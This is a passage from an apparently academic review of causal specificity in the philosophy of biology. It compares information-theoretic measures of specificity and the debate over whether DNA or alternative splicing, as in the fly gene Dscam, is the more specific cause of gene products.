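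When we score polymerase, p is the probability that we supply it, but when we score DNA, p describes the background against which we change the DNA. A cause's specificity score therefore depends on how the other causes vary as well as on its own intervention distribution. The dependence on other causes creates more problems when causes interact.

Other measures of causal strength need probabilities too. In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Dominik Janzing and colleagues treat each arrow in a causal diagram as a communication channel that an intervention can corrupt. They cut an arrow, feed random values into its receiving end, and measure how far the resulting distribution lies from the original. In the simple cell, their method gives the same scores as before, 2p for DNA and h(p) for polymerase. They argue that several rival measures violate reasonable requirements on causal strength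 even in diagrams of three or fewer variables. One of these, information flow, is closely related to the specificity measure because it replaces observation with intervention in the definition of mutual information. The criticism has less force if one wants to know how much control someone would gain by setting a variable, because Janzing and colleagues ask how much an arrow contributes to the distribution a system already has.

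### Three intervention distributions

Biologists and philosophers have defended three main ways of choosing the distribution, labeled INF, SAD and REL. INF, originally the name of Woodward's condition, now also means giving every possible state of the cause the same weight. SAD (specific actual difference making) uses the states that occur in a real population, at their real frequencies. REL uses only the states that biologically normal changes could produce.

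| Distribution | Question it answers | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| INF | How much control could someone have by setting this cause to any of its possible states? | Woodward's analysis; Griffiths and Stotz, for research on potential causes |
| SAD | How much does the cause's real variation contribute to the differences in this population? | Waters, for classical genetics |
| REL | How much control comes from changes in this cause that could happen naturally in a living organism? | Weber |

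INF, SAD and REL can give very different values for the same gene. Suppose a gene has eight possible sequences, each with its own transcript, and polymerase is always present. In a certain population, 90% of cells have one sequence and 10% have another. Natural mutations could produce four of the eight sequences without killing the cell. The gene scores 3 bits on INF, 0.47 bits on SAD and, if those four sequences get equal weights, 2 bits on REL.

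INF fits Woodward's original idea best because it doesn't favour any state over the others. Bourrat says that Griffiths and Stotz recommend it for behavioural, developmental and systems biology, where researchers often care more about what a cause could do than what it is doing. But researchers have to decide which states count as possible. A stretch of DNA with n bases has 4ⁿ possible sequences, so its INF score for its own transcript is 2n bits, and a biologist can raise the score by considering longer stretches.

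Weber's more serious objection concerns transfer RNA (tRNA). Each type of tRNA recognises certain triplets of bases in the mRNA and brings the matching amino acid to the growing protein. Someone who held the mRNA fixed and swapped the tRNAs after every step could make any amino acid sequence of the same length. On INF, tRNA is therefore about as specific as mRNA, although biologists usually count tRNA as part of the cell's machinery and not as a source of information. tRNA scores slightly higher than mRNA if the experimenter picks each of the 20 amino acids equally often, which gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, per position in the protein. Picking equally among the 61 mRNA triplets that code for an amino acid gives only 4.14 bits, because some amino acids have six triplets and others have one.

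SAD correctly gives tRNA a score near zero. The genetic code hardly varies across living things (Weber mentions mitochondria and the parasites that cause sleeping sickness as exceptions), so the actual variation in tRNA contributes almost nothing to differences among proteins. Like Waters's own account, though, SAD fails where DNA and mRNA don't vary either. The cells that develop into red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so within a population of them the mRNA scores zero for the protein's sequence, even though biologists describe its role there just as they do in any other cell.

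Observing the population gives the proportions that SAD uses for the values of the cause, but someone must still assign those values independently of everything else. Simoes and colleagues define an "intervention protocol" as a random variable that has the same possible values as the cause and is independent of all the other variables. Without that independence, the measure would again treat the barometer as a cause of the storm.

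Weber also doubts that SAD represents Waters correctly, because he takes Waters to count the potential states of difference makers as well as the actual ones. On this reading, a gene with two common alleles could count as highly specific because it might have had many other sequences. This matters for the later dispute over DNA and splicing factors, where the choice of distribution determines which cause ranks as most specific.

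### What counts as biologically normal

With REL, Weber tries to keep INF's focus on possible changes while excluding contrived ones. Besides meeting Woodward's conditions, a biologically normal intervention must make a change that a natural process, such as spontaneous mutation or an error in copying DNA, could have produced. The change must also be compatible with the organism's continued existence. A genetic engineer's alteration can therefore be biologically normal, provided it could also have arisen naturally.

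Replacing one mRNA with another usually passes both tests. Replacing the tRNAs does not, because the altered tRNAs would introduce errors into every other protein the cell makes and kill the cell. Weber grants that the cell could survive an intervention that altered only the tRNA molecules working on one protein and removed them immediately afterwards, but he sees no natural process that would do this. The tests do not exclude splicing factors, but DNA and mRNA rank as the most specific of the remaining causes because they have vastly more permitted states.

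Weber considered getting the same result from Lewis's idea that only small alterations count. An experimenter can specify a whole protein by changing one mRNA molecule once, whereas the tRNA method requires a new change at each step. He gave this up because he could not see why the size of a change should matter to the explanation, or how to measure it. He thought biological normality matters because much of biology is about how organisms stay alive, reproduce and evolve, and only changes that can occur in living things bear on that. He compares the biologist to a student who has failed a test after a night of drinking. She would have avoided the bad grade if she had not been drinking or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is worth her attention.

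This is a good reason for a physiologist to use REL, but a weaker one for a protein engineer, who may want to alter tRNAs precisely because nature keeps them constant. The two conditions also don't draw a sharp boundary. Some natural mutations in DNA kill the cell, and Weber keeps them on the list by supposing that something else makes up for the lost function. One could suppose the same for a cell with altered tRNAs. Weber answers that the first supposition stays much closer to normal functioning. This is plausible, but the boundary then depends on a judgement about how close to normal functioning a supposition must stay.

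Weber's conditions also specify which states count without giving their probabilities. If the permitted DNA sequences are weighted equally, REL is just INF calculated over fewer sequences. Weighting them by how often mutation produces them lowers the score, because common mutations dominate. Weber's conclusion about DNA probably holds under either weighting, since DNA has so many more states than a splicing factor. When two causes are more closely matched, the choice of weighting could determine which one scores as more specific.

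### Taking the maximum

Instead of choosing one distribution, one can take the maximum mutual information over all of them. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can get through the channel per use. For a cause, it measures how much control the best distribution over its settings would give.

Capacity is never lower than the INF score and can be higher. Suppose three settings of a radio dial bring in station A and a fourth brings in station B. With equal weights, the dial's INF score is 0.81 bits. Choosing the fourth setting half the time raises the mutual information to 1 bit, which is the dial's capacity. Capacity also has the advantage that it doesn't change when one setting turns out to be two settings with the same effect.

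Capacity leaves out how often the useful states occur and whether anything could bring them about. A cause that has never varied in any organism can have a huge capacity, as tRNA does. Capacity also leaves out how much of a cause's range is useless. Suppose a dial has a hundred positions, of which one always brings in station A, one always brings in station B, and the other 98 pick one of the two at random. Its capacity is 1 bit, the same as that of a perfect two-way switch, because an operator who knows the dial can avoid the 98 unreliable positions. If all the positions are equally likely, as when someone turns the dial blindly, the mutual information is only 0.02 bits.

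Taking the maximum does not remove the dependence on background conditions either. In the simple cell, DNA has a capacity of 2p bits, where p is the probability that polymerase is present, and polymerase has a capacity of 1 bit. DNA still has the lower capacity whenever polymerase is present less than half the time.

### Splitting and merging states

A probability distribution requires a list of states, which can be drawn up in different ways. Bourrat describes two invented strains of bacteria. In one, a gene has four alleles, two that make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic and two that do not. In the other, the gene has only two alleles, one of each kind. If the alleles within each strain are weighted equally, the gene scores 1 bit in both strains. The gene in the first strain still scores 1 bit if its two resistant alleles are merged into one state and its two non-resistant alleles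 into another.

This works because each merged state has the combined probability of its members. Reapplying equal weights after changing the list can change the score. Suppose the resistant allele in the second strain turns out to be three alleles that differ only at a base with no effect on resistance. Weighting the four states on the new list equally gives resistance a probability of three quarters, and the score falls from 1 bit to 0.81, although nothing about the bacteria has changed. Anyone who relies on INF therefore has to justify the list of states as well as the decision to weight them equally.

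Merging states of the cause that have different effects loses information. If a biologist studying the simple cell can tell two pairs of DNA sequences apart but not the sequences within each pair, DNA's score falls from 2p to p. As long as each merged state has the total probability of the states it combines, merging states of the cause or the effect never raises the score, so splitting them never lowers it.

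Changing the list of effects can reverse a ranking, as it did for the radio. The tie between DNA and polymerase at p = 0.5 depends on treating "no RNA" as a fifth outcome alongside the four transcripts. Three other descriptions of the same cell give different results:

| Effect that the biologist records | DNA | Polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| Which transcript, or none | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only whether the cell makes RNA | 0 | 1 bit |
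| Only which sequence, in cells that make RNA | 2 bits | 0 |
| Which transcript or none, and whether there is a little or a lot | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

The last row assumes that polymerase, when present, is equally likely to be scarce or plentiful, and that the amount of RNA varies accordingly. The third row is closest to what biologists usually mean when they say that DNA determines the sequence. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* makes the same distinction for proteins, observing that polymerase affects whether and how fast a cell makes a protein but cannot be used to manipulate the protein's sequence. The tie at 1 bit is therefore no evidence that DNA and polymerase are on a par with respect to sequence, because it mixes a question about sequence with one about production.

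Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed a rule for choosing the list of states. As Bourrat reports it, the rule is to merge states so that the entropy of the cause is as small as possible while the mutual information stays as large as possible. For the first strain of bacteria, this means merging four alleles into two, because the finer list adds entropy but no control. Bourrat also extends the rule to the effect, which Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz did not discuss.

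Bourrat thinks this is right for a single experiment but wrong for a research programme that compares many strains. Setting the merged state to "resistant" means introducing one of two mutations at random, whereas making the second strain resistant means introducing one particular mutation. These are different kinds of intervention, and a comparison should use the same kind throughout. Across many strains and traits, single mutations will on average carry more information than random mixtures of them, so Bourrat keeps all four alleles separate. He admits that any case belongs to indefinitely many wider classes, which may favour different lists, and he doesn't claim to solve that problem. His rule makes scores comparable within a research programme, but researchers still choose which cases belong together.

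The choice also affects whether a coarse description of a cause can explain better than a detailed one. Woodward's notion of proportionality favours leaving out irrelevant detail, and philosophers often use it to defend higher-level explanations. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) argues that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, and turns to specificity instead. When range of influence is measured by mutual information, a coarse description can at best match the detailed one.

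### States without order or distance

Bourrat and the philosophers whose work he extends restrict their analyses to nominal variables, whose values are labels with no order or distance between them. DNA sequences fit this description fairly well, but the positions on a radio dial have an order that listeners use. If someone rewired the dial so that neighbouring positions brought in unrelated stations, its specificity score would stay the same as long as each position still had its own station.

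The score also does not depend on how much the effects differ from one another. Suppose two drugs each have four equally likely doses, and each dose reliably produces a different blood pressure. Both drugs score 2 bits, even if the four pressures are one unit apart for one drug and twenty units apart for the other. Yet Bourrat's own description of range of influence includes how much the effects of different interventions differ, so the measure captures only part of the idea it is meant to make precise.

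Continuous variables again raise the problem of how to divide states, because they have no fixed list of states. If a sliding control determines its effect perfectly, dividing the range of both into 10 equal intervals gives a score of 3.32 bits, and dividing it into 1,000 gives 9.97 bits. The score grows without limit as the intervals narrow. Random error limits it. If the effect misses its target by a random amount spread evenly over a hundredth of the range, the score levels off at about 6.65 bits as the intervals narrow. Simoes and colleagues define their measures only for variables with finitely many values and leave the continuous case to future work. Neural network activations are continuous, so anyone scoring them has to choose the intervals or say where the noise comes from.

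## DNA against splicing factors: which cause ranks first, and whether it explains more

Waters suggested in a footnote that DNA is a more specific cause than splicing. Griffiths and colleagues tested this with their measure and found that splicing can match DNA and sometimes far exceed it. Weber then used the same formula and ranked DNA first. The two sides disagree mainly about which states of each cause to count, not about the arithmetic.

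### A fly gene with 38,016 products

The widest gap between the two causes comes from Dscam, a fruit fly gene for a protein on the surface of neurons that appears to help cells interact with particular other cells. Dscam has four groups of alternative exons (the coding stretches that a cell keeps when it splices), with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and a finished transcript contains one exon from each group. Multiplying the group sizes gives 38,016 possible transcripts, each of which can lead to a different protein. All the neurons in a fly's brain have the same Dscam gene, so the differences among their Dscam transcripts come from splicing.

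To compare the two causes, let D be the gene that a cell transcribes, S the way it splices the transcript, and R the finished RNA. One can add up the information that D and S together give about R in either order:

I(R; D̂, Ŝ) = I(R; D̂) + I(R; Ŝ | D̂) = I(R; Ŝ) + I(R; D̂ | Ŝ).

The term I(R; Ŝ | D̂) is what setting S adds for someone who already knows D. In Griffiths and colleagues' model, splicing acts after transcription, so each state of S is a way of splicing one particular gene's transcript. Anyone who knows S then knows D as well, and learning D adds nothing: I(R; D̂ | Ŝ) = 0. This leaves

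I(R; Ŝ) = I(R; D̂) + I(R; Ŝ | D̂).

The last term can't be negative, so splicing can never score below DNA in this model. That follows from the definition of S, which gives splicing credit for information that came from the gene. If S instead listed instructions that could apply to any gene, such as "keep the third alternative exon", knowing S would not reveal D and the equation would fail. It is fairer to set what splicing adds, I(R; Ŝ | D̂), against DNA's own score. If all genes and all variants are equally likely, these are simply the logarithms of the number of variants per gene and the number of genes. The figures that Weber reports from Griffiths and colleagues match this comparison:

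| Case | Genes | Variants per gene | Splicing | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dscam in the neurons of one fly | 1 | 38,016 | 15.2 bits | 0 |
| The two related human genes | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
| An idealised class of genes, based on vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | 100 | 150 | 7.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

Griffiths and colleagues concluded that DNA and splicing are both important sources of diversity in the large class. They gave every variant the same probability because they had no data on the real frequencies. Weber points out that this conflicts with their aim of measuring the actual variation in a population (SAD), where some variants are bound to be more common than others.

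The two narrower leads depend on this assumption. If each of the 100 genes produced one variant half the time and its other 149 variants equally often the rest of the time, splicing would add 4.6 bits instead of 7.2, and DNA would lead. For the human genes, DNA would lead if one variant made up 80% of each gene's transcripts and the other two 10% each, which would bring splicing down to 0.92 bits. In the fly case, DNA scores zero whatever the frequencies, so splicing leads as long as the neurons make more than one variant.

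Griffiths and colleagues also set out to measure how cells within one organism differ from place to place and over time. Their figures therefore leave out how genes and splicing machinery change over generations, and Weber's reply depends on those changes.

### Weber's case for DNA

Weber argues that scores for actual variation are a poor basis for comparing causes across cases, because they change with the abundance of each variant in the chosen population. He instead counts biologically normal variation (REL), which includes states that never occur but that natural processes could produce. The comparison then depends on how many of these unused states each cause has.

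Griffiths and colleagues had suggested that the splicing machinery could vary more than it does in any one population, because it evolves. Weber disagrees, arguing that one must hold the transcript fixed to see what splicing contributes. The machinery finds where to cut by recognising three short signals, which mark the beginning of a non-coding stretch, a point inside it and its end. If the enzymes evolved to recognise different signals, they would be very unlikely to find a set of them in an unchanged Dscam transcript. The cell would stop splicing that transcript, and no new variants would appear. Evolution can also repeat, shuffle or invert exons, but it does so by changing the gene, so Weber doesn't credit those changes to splicing.

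Someone could still get a huge variety of products from one transcript by changing the enzymes after every cut so that they recognized a new signal each time. This is the splicing version of swapping a cell's tRNAs at every step of protein synthesis, and Weber excludes it for the same reason. INF would include it because the measure counts every possible state.

DNA has enormous reserves by comparison. Weber takes a gene with 999 coding bases, which is about average and specifies a protein of 333 amino acids. There are 20³³³ possible proteins of that length, so the gene could score about 1,439 bits (he prints 1,441.6). Nearly all of these proteins will never exist, and Weber anticipates the complaint that they are therefore irrelevant. He narrows the range to proteins that differ from the original at two positions, which two mutations could produce within a few generations. The gene's score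 is then

log₂(½ × 333 × 332 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits.

Here ½ × 333 × 332 is the number of pairs of positions, and 20² is the number of ways to fill a pair. The total is just over 22 million proteins, compared with 38,016 for splicing. Insertions, deletions and other natural mutations would raise the DNA total further.

Weber (2017), in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, looks for a clearer criterion than biological normality, which he admits is a difficult concept. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Library of Mendel", an imaginary library of every genome that can be written with the four DNA bases. An organism is biologically possible relative to an existing genome if its own genome is accessible from the existing one. Maximilian Huber turned accessibility into a distance, the smallest number of edits needed to convert one string of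 bases into the other, so possibility comes in degrees. For example, GATTC is two edits from GTTTA.

This lets Weber compare causes at a given level of possibility, which he does by counting the distinct effects each can produce instead of using the information-theoretic formula. Two mutations again give 22,111,200 proteins. He says this is for a protein of 300 amino acids, but the number is for 333, and 300 would give 17,940,000. An experimenter could make the same proteins by manipulating tRNA, but would need at least four interventions for each protein, because the tRNAs have to return to normal after each substitution. The tRNA route is therefore less biologically possible. For splicing, he repeats that only enzymes that changed between cuts could add to the 38,016 variants. He concludes that there are levels of biological possibility at which DNA and mRNA are the most specific causes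 of protein sequence.

### Whether both sides apply the same standard

Griffiths and colleagues insisted that any test of relevance must apply equally strictly to genetic and non-genetic causes, and Weber accepts this. One way to test his result is to vary the number of amino acid changes that count. The table below includes every protein with at most the stated number of changes, weighted equally. The longer protein has 2,000 amino acids, the number that Dscam's roughly 6,000 coding bases would specify.

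| Amino acid changes allowed | DNA, protein of 333 | DNA, protein of 2,000 | Splicing of Dscam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15.2 bits |
| One | 12.6 bits | 15.2 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Two | 24.3 bits | 29.4 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Any number | 1,439 bits | 8,644 bits | 15.2 bits |

(Weber's 24.4 is slightly higher than the 24.3 here because he includes the original amino acid among the options at each position.)

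Weber claims only that DNA ranks first at some levels of possibility, and the table supports him for two or more changes. It also supports Griffiths and colleagues, because their comparison belongs in the top row. A biologist comparing the neurons of a single fly has little reason to use another row, because neurons can differ in their splicing without a mutation.

The lower rows also overstate DNA's score. A single base change can turn a triplet into only nine others, so two point mutations can produce fewer proteins than the table assumes. Correcting for this lowers the shorter protein's score to about 22 bits at most, still well above 15.2. Giving the mutants realistic probabilities lowers the score much more. If one cell in a thousand had one of Weber's double mutants and the rest had the original gene, DNA would score about 0.04 bits.

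Weber could answer that the rarity of mutations does not matter because he is measuring what DNA could do. But he says that splicing errors, in which the machinery cuts at a stretch of RNA that is not a real signal, are unlikely to add much to the specificity of splicing because they are infrequent and random. Mutations are infrequent and random too, and he counts millions of them at full weight. The best defence of this difference is that a mutation is a lasting state of the gene, which gives the same altered protein every time the cell uses it, whereas a splicing error happens once. On that view, splicing errors make the effect less predictable without adding to the states the cause can take. This distinction is reasonable, but it is based on reliability rather than on how often the states occur in nature.

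Weber also holds the two causes to different standards of viability. His argument that splicing has no reserves is about enzymes that recognize new signals. A changed splicing factor might instead use the existing signals differently, for example by keeping several exons from a group where the cell normally keeps one. If any combination of Dscam's 95 alternative exons were possible, splicing would score 95 bits, far more than two mutations in the DNA allow. Weber has grounds for excluding most of those combinations, since they would probably give useless proteins and a fly might not survive the change. However, he counts 22 million double mutants of the DNA without checking how many of them work.

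Huber's edit distance does not settle this, because it applies only to strings of bases. Weber acknowledges that he is assuming someone could extend it to tRNA populations and splicing enzymes. Until someone does, we cannot say how many base changes equal one change to a cell's tRNAs. Weber's claim that the tRNA route requires a larger change is very plausible, since it means replacing every tRNA molecule of some type or intercepting particular molecules at the right moment. Splicing is a harder case, because a cell moves from one Dscam variant to another during normal development without any edit to its DNA.

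It is also unclear what counts as one cause. The splicing variable covers many proteins acting together, and sixteen on/off switches would be enough to pick out more than 38,016 variants, though none could score more than 1 bit alone. Griffiths and Stotz have argued that cells generally determine their gene products this way, by recruiting different combinations of factors. Margaret Farrell concludes in *Causal selection in context* that often no single factor is a specific cause of the product. But the same reasoning applies to DNA, because a gene's score also comes from hundreds of bases that contribute at most 2 bits each. Those bases belong to a single molecule that the cell copies as a unit, which is a reason to treat a gene as one variable and splicing as several, but the formula works equally well on either grouping.

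In *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, Baxter argues that no estimate can end the dispute until philosophers agree on which variation is relevant, because each side's standard, applied consistently, ranks a different cause first. She adds that both sides leave out variants that matter to the biologists who study Dscam. Neither actual nor biologically normal variation includes the chimeric proteins that these biologists build from parts of different natural variants to find out which parts recognise which.

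The conflict is less serious than it looks because the two scores suit different questions. Splicing is the cause to cite when asking why two neurons in the same fly make different Dscam proteins, while the gene is the cause to cite when asking why those proteins don't have the sequences that a few recent mutations would have given them. Both answers can be correct, and neither makes DNA or splicing the more specific cause in general.

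### Does a higher score explain more?

Suppose the two sides agreed on a list of states and their probabilities. The main reason to think the higher-scoring cause would explain more comes from interventionism, which holds that explaining an effect means showing how it would have differed if the cause had been different. As Baxter notes, we can answer more of these what-if questions with a dial-like cause than with a switch. This argument is persuasive when people want to know which of many possible effects will occur, but weaker when they only want to know whether something will happen.

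In *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, Baxter (2018) points to loss-of-function studies, a central method in biology and the source of many explanations that cite genes. In a knockout experiment, for example, biologists use a gene as a switch, preventing it from being active at all and seeing what changes in the organism. Baxter argues that neither specificity nor actual difference making explains why biologists single out genes in such cases. Biologists can also reduce a gene's activity by degrees, in a knockdown experiment. But *Causal selection in context* reports her later observation that both kinds of experiment are prominent in genetics, and that even a finely adjustable gene may affect a trait only when its activity crosses a threshold.

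A defender of the measure can accept all of this by describing the effect more coarsely. If the question is whether a fly develops eyes, the effect has two states, and a gene that reliably determines which one occurs scores 1 bit, the maximum for that effect. A knockout is then maximally specific. But many other causes can also score 1 bit, including any poison that reliably stops eyes from forming, so they tie with the gene. Biologists who pick the gene over the poison must be using some other criterion.

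Diseases raise the same problem. Farrell points out that Huntington's disease is a textbook genetic disease, yet both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent. The example is not clear-cut, though, because the mutation is a repeated run of three bases, and people with more repeats tend to develop symptoms earlier, so the gene's effect on the age of onset varies by degree.

Her example of phenylketonuria is stronger. People with this disease inherit mutations that stop the body from breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The severity of their symptoms varies in fine steps with how much phenylalanine they eat, but is only loosely related to which mutation they have. Diet and gene are both actual difference makers, and diet is the more specific cause of severity, yet biologists still describe the disease as genetic. Waters can reply that this description is about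 who has the disease, rather than how severe it is. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, and only people with the mutations become ill, so the gene accounts for who has the disease. Doctors who want to control its severity already concentrate on diet. The reply works only because it changes the population from patients to people in general, and the effect from severity to having the disease. Someone has to choose the population and the effect before specificity can be used to rank causes.

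Farrell also describes a specific cause that isn't genetic. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea raised wood frog tadpoles under gradually increasing levels of danger, varying either the number of predators or the amount of prey they ate. The tadpoles' body measurements changed in similarly fine steps. The example counts against the idea that specificity explains biologists' preference for genes. If anything, it supports using specificity to select causes, since the ecologists chose to study a specific cause.

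### Specific binding and specific position

Biologists have their own uses of the word "specific", which are easy to mistake for evidence about causal specificity. A biochemist calls an enzyme specific if it acts on only one molecule or a few. Oliver Lean argued against equating this chemical specificity with causal specificity in his talk "Chemical Specificity is Not Fine-Grained Control", part of a 2018 Philosophy of Science Association symposium, *Causal and Informational Specificity in Biological Practice*.

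Suppose a lock opens for only one key out of 1,000. If someone picks a key at random, the choice of key has about 0.01 bits of mutual information with whether the lock opens, because it almost always stays shut. A badly made lock that opens for 500 of the keys scores 1 bit. The first lock is more specific in the chemist's sense, but it gets the lower score. Taking the maximum over all probability distributions on the keys would give both locks 1 bit, so the more selective lock still wouldn't rank higher.

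Selective binding and fine-grained control are still connected, because the first often makes the second possible. If 1,000 doors each had a lock that took a different key, whoever chose the key would control exactly which door opened, but they would lose that control if every key fitted every lock. DNA depends on chemical fit in the same way, because each base in the template pairs with a particular partner as the cell builds the RNA. However, a single selective molecule may offer no more control than a switch.

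Alan Love's talk at the same Philosophy of Science Association symposium was about positional information and the measurement of specificity. Cells in an embryo develop differently depending on where they are, and many detect their position from the concentration of a substance that is plentiful at one end of a tissue and scarce at the other. Suppose eight cells in a row each receive a different concentration and become eight different types in response. If an experimenter gave a cell each of the eight concentrations equally often, the concentration's specificity for cell type would be 3 bits. If cells could only distinguish high from low, it would be 1 bit. The DNA is the same in all eight cells, so its specificity for the differences among them is zero, as it was for the fly's neurons.

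Unlike most cases, this one has a natural set of weights. The tissue has one cell at each position, so equal probabilities describe what happens and don't have to be assumed. An experimenter would still have to intervene on the concentration, since a correlation in an undisturbed embryo is not enough. A defender of DNA can add that the same concentration may lead to different structures in different species, because their genes respond to it differently. For differences between species, the gene could easily score higher than the gradient.

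### Causes that nature doesn't vary

Waters and Weber both treat tRNA as the standard example of a cause whose potential specificity biologists ignore. Baxter, in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, answers with a technique that Peter Schultz's laboratory developed around 2000. A cell normally stops adding amino acids to a protein when it reaches certain triplets in the mRNA. Schultz's group engineered a tRNA that recognises one of these stop triplets and delivers an artificial amino acid instead. Researchers can insert the artificial amino acid at almost any point in a protein by putting the stop triplet at the corresponding place in the gene. The technique works in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells.

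Researchers have engineered tRNAs that carry different artificial amino acids, but they can use the same stop triplet with all of them. The difference between the tRNAs therefore explains why a protein contains one artificial amino acid rather than another, and the triplet can't. Waters and Weber excluded this cause, but it is the specific one in this setting, and biologists cite it.

Baxter argues that such tools explain the artificial effects they produce, as well as helping biologists observe nature, and that biologists rely on those effects to draw conclusions about natural processes. For example, biologists often attach the gene for a fluorescent protein to a gene they are studying, so that cells glow when the studied gene is active. Different versions of the fluorescent gene give different colours, and a biologist who sees yellow instead of cyan has to know which sequence causes which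 colour. Many of these versions involve more than two amino acid changes, so Weber's two-change limit would exclude sequences that experimenters routinely use.

Baxter proposes that fine-grained influence on living processes is explanatory however researchers achieve it, as long as the result can function to some degree in a living thing. On this view, the research programme determines which kinds of influence matter. Weber has a good answer to the examples, because he claims only that biological normality is appropriate "in at least some biological contexts". But this answer concedes Baxter's main point. A ranking that suits one research programme doesn't show which causes matter in another, so anyone who scores DNA needs to state which programme the score belongs to.

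### Whether a difference in degree can refute parity

In *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, Ferreira Ruiz (2021) argues that the dispute would continue even if everyone agreed on which states to count. In her view, the two factors Weber identified, the number of states and how closely they pair off, are independent. She calls them repertoire and connectedness. An on/off switch has the smallest useful repertoire and perfect connectedness, so it belongs at the bottom of the scale if repertoire matters more and at the top if connectedness does. The concept of specificity doesn't determine which matters more.

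She denies that mutual information solves this, since it can give the same score to causes with very different mappings, as it did with the coarse dial and the switch. She also argues that the measure misrepresents the cause's repertoire because it sets the cause to a single value. This second objection is mistaken, because the conditional entropy averages over all the values the experimenter might set. A larger repertoire therefore raises the score when the extra states make a difference to the effect. Her objection to combining the two parts in one number is harder to answer, since the formula fixes the trade-off between range and reliability in a way that may not match anyone's priorities.

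Ferreira Ruiz also asks what a numerical difference could prove about parity. Waters originally wrote as if DNA were specific and polymerase were not, which would be a difference in kind. Once specificity comes in degrees, a defender of parity can say that genes and splicing factors share a single property, and that having more of it doesn't make a cause special. An opponent can reply that a large enough difference does make a cause special. Measuring specificity can't settle this dispute, because the two sides would disagree about what any result implies for parity.

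A difference in degree can be objective and important, as it is between a mountain and a molehill. DNA's lead over bacterial polymerase as a cause of RNA sequence is such a difference, because few reasonable choices of states would reverse it. But small changes in the question can reverse the ranking of DNA and splicing factors. Weber argued in *Causal Selection versus Causal Parity in Biology* that neither Waters's account nor Woodward's adequately answers the parity thesis, so he added biological normality to specificity.

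### Specificity and the history of genetics

Philosophers who defend specificity as a criterion for selecting causes usually look at successful explanations and ask what the cited causes have in common. Farrell argues in *Causal selection in context* that this method suffers from sampling bias. Scientists can cite only the causes their tools let them study, and many tools in genetics exploit the pairing between complementary strands of DNA and RNA. A field with such tools will produce many successful explanations that cite genes. Other causes may be missing from the sample because scientists had no easy way to manipulate them.

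She supports this with Helen Longino's work on the study of human behaviour. Longino found that researchers mostly take up questions and results from others who share their approach and methods. A group that studies genes therefore tends to keep asking questions that can be answered by studying genes. In an earlier version of her argument, also titled *Causal selection in context*, Farrell distinguished effects close to DNA from more distant ones. DNA's causal properties may explain why genetics succeeded with RNA and protein sequences. For traits many causal steps from DNA, such as body size, she thinks the availability of the genetic framework better explains the success of genetics.

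One reply is that the tools work because DNA is specific. A researcher can find or silence a chosen gene only because a strand with the right sequence binds to that gene and not to thousands of others, so history and causal structure support the same conclusion. Farrell considers a similar reply and answers that a tool may use DNA's sequence to find a gene without using the gene's specificity for the effect under study. A knockout, for example, depends on the sequence to reach its target but then treats the target as an on/off switch.

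Another reply is that a standard's origin doesn't determine its worth. DNA would score the same if geneticists had developed their tools for some other reason, and Farrell does not claim that biologists are wrong to cite genes. Her argument does show that the success of many explanations citing specific causes isn't enough to establish that specificity made them good, though this is often inferred. Better evidence would come from cases in which researchers could manipulate a specific cause and a less specific one equally easily, and their choice affected how well they could predict or control something new.

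## Measuring one-to-one correspondence

One of Ferreira Ruiz's objections to mutual information was that causes with very different mappings can get the same score. Bourrat had already proposed a remedy that keeps mutual information as the measure of range of influence and adds a second measure of how close the mapping between the states of the cause and the effect is to one-to-one. One-to-one correspondence is Woodward's other sense of specificity.

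### Three mappings with the same score

Suppose an experimenter sets each state of a cause equally often in three different systems. In the first, the cause has two states, and each produces a different effect. In the second, the cause has four states and there are two effects, each produced by two of the states. In the third, the cause has two states and there are four effects. Each state produces one of two effects at random, and the two states share no effects.

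Mutual information is 1 bit in every case, as it was for the faulty radios, but the difference between the mappings can matter in a laboratory. Bourrat describes two hypothetical strains of bacteria, one with the two-to-two mapping and one with the four-to-two mapping. In the strain with two alleles, swapping one for the other always changes whether the bacteria resist the antibiotic. In the strain with four, swapping an allele for one of the other three changes resistance only two times in three, because one of the three has the same effect as the original.

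Bourrat's second number is the variation of information:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(Ĉ | E) + H(E | Ĉ).

| Mapping | Mutual information | H(Ĉ \| E) | H(E \| Ĉ) | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes, two effects | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four causes, two effects | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two causes, four effects | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

H(Ĉ | E) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known. It is above zero when several states of the cause produce the same effect, as with the four alleles. H(E | Ĉ) is the term subtracted from H(E) to get mutual information, and it is above zero when one setting of the cause can produce several effects. The sum is zero only if the states of the cause and effect correspond one to one. Larger values mean a worse match, so the measure decreases as specificity increases.

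In Bourrat's terms, the four-to-two mapping lacks "specificity of the cause for the effect", and the two-to-four mapping lacks "specificity of the effect for the cause". Gebharter and Eronen swap these labels because they think a cause that is specific for its effect should give control over that effect.

He assigns the two measures this way because each can detect a difference that the other misses. A perfect dial with four positions has a wider range than a perfect dial with two, and its mutual information is 2 bits instead of 1, while the variation of information is zero for both. In the table, the variation of information changes while mutual information stays the same.

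### Adjusting for size

The variation of information grows with the size of a system, even when the mapping gets no further from one-to-one. A coarse dial with four settings and two stations has a variation of 1 bit, and two such dials side by side have 2 bits. Bourrat therefore divides the variation by the joint entropy H(E, Ĉ), the uncertainty about the cause and the effect together. This normalised variation runs from 0, for a one-to-one mapping, to 1, when setting the cause makes no difference to the effect. It is 0.5 for both the single dial and the pair.

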